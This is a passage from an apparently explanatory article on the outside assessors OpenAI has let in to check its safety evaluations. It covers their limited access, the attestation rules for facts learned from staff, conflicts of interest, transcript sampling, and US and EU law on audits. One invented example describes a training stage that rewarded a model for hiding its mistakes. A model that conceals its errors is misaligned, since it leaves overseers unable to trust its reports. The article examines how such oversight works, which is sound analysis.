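Transluce will examine the observations behind OpenAI's own evaluation results more directly than the other outside assessors. It has six weeks to do so and plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it finds a faulty test that affected only such a model, outsiders may never learn which result was wrong.

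Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If information is redacted, Apollo may explain how this affects readers' ability to judge the result. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

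Critics compared all this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack and only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

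The newsletter's author welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also quoted Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. During his last week there, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to do so after Altman's public promise. Balesni may hold a grievance over his dismissal, but he was in a position to see the talks, and the published terms support his account of how limited the access was.

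### Facts learned from staff

Under its agreement, Apollo may publish a fact it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that one stage of training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo can search the training data for examples and publish what it finds. If the data are inconclusive, it can ask OpenAI to formally attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo has to leave the claim out, but it may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

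There is a good case for requiring confirmation, because the engineer may have misremembered or heard about the reward from someone else. An anonymous lunch-table remark also lacks the named observer that Neurath wanted in every report. An attestation at least makes the company answerable for the statement.

OpenAI has much more reason to attest to facts that make it look careful than to facts that make it look careless, so the information from staff that reaches the public will tend to be favourable, except where Apollo finds its own proof. Refusals are also hard to interpret, because OpenAI might decline if the claim is false, if it reveals a trade secret, or if the company's lawyers are reluctant to sign anything. Apollo could make refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested on each subject and how many OpenAI declined.

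What Apollo can prove independently depends on which records it can open. In the invented case, the quickest confirmation might be a Slack conversation in which engineers discussed the reward, but Apollo can't read Slack. It can also speak only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which would discourage most people with something awkward to report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

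### Secrets, money and the choice of assessor

The companies mainly worry that an assessor's staff could take trade secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the parties discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Observers might protect secrets, but they would also hear every question an assessor asked an engineer. The ban would be less intrusive, though it would make it harder for one person to compare how the companies run their tests.

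Security is a reasonable concern too. METR disclosed two incidents at its own offices in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. An assessor with copies of unreleased models or training data would be a far more attractive target. That is a good reason to require assessors to work on company computers, as METR's staff do at Anthropic.

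Neither concern is a reason for the companies to choose their own assessors. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can often approve each member of a team, and lists the different terms OpenAI gave different assessors. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's announcement and Apollo's terms support much of the criticism.

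More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter in which evaluators ask for control over their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR separately proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and disclose all limits on access. Existing contracts can restrict evaluators much more. Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath similarly barred Epoch from naming OpenAI.

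News reports about the autumn agreements mention no fees, so the only evidence about who pays is more general. Stan Ventures, summarizing OpenAI's 2025 policy, reports that assessors receive either funding or cheaper computing, and that OpenAI never ties payment to the results. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but a company can still decide whom to invite back. METR, which reported raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, is less exposed to that pressure than a small contractor would be. Goodfire's position is more delicate, since OpenAI had considered buying it for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down, according to a report by The Information that the newsletter cites.

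Other critics think the teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of inspectors, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

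He is right that six people can't read everything, but a random sample would be enough to check for common errors. As with METR's own runs, finding no serious misgrading in a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts would show that it is rare, whether the company holds ten thousand transcripts or ten million. Two people could rate 200 pieces of work for Anthropic's automation index in a few weeks at most. But the assessors have to draw the sample themselves from a complete list. Six assessors with that list would be better placed than a hundred with files the company chose. Random samples are poor at finding very rare events, such as a single disastrous run among millions, so for those the assessors would still depend on the company's monitoring and on tips from its staff.

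### What the law adds

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026. The Accord is a voluntary, one-page document that includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures but doesn't set out how the evaluations should work. OpenAI describes its own commitment as independent assessments of its "safety controls", which an assessor could examine without seeing any raw evaluation records. For example, the assessor might confirm that the company has a review committee and a rule for delaying a release, but never check whether the scores the committee saw were right. OpenAI's November agreements, which it counts towards this commitment, do open some raw records, but the Accord leaves companies free to decide whether to go that far.

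State bills in Illinois (SB 315) and California (AB 1405 and SB 813) also address private auditors. A law can require an audit without specifying what the auditor may inspect. Minutes and signatures may be enough if the auditor only has to check whether a company followed its published safety policy, but checking whether its evaluation results are true requires transcripts, answer keys and grades.

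The 2025 texts of the Californian proposals dealt mostly with the auditors. AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with a state agency and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. These measures could help with conflicts of interest, but registration wouldn't entitle an auditor to any particular record. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give developers some protection in lawsuits. Each body would write its own auditing plan, so one might demand raw transcripts while another accepted written procedures. Developers could choose the body that asked for less, unless the attorney general refused to designate it.

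Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to assess its compliance with the Act. This is broad enough to cover the raw records of an evaluation, if the Commission can show that it needs them. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate the model when the documents are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API (a connection for other software) or other technical means.

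The experts could therefore run their own tests instead of relying only on a company's transcripts. The Commission would choose the experts, which addresses the complaint that companies pick their own assessors. The public might still see little of what they found, because the Act protects trade secrets. A voluntary code of practice under the Act calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

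The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access to its model or supplying incorrect information. By contrast, when OpenAI refuses Apollo an attestation, Apollo can only report the refusal.
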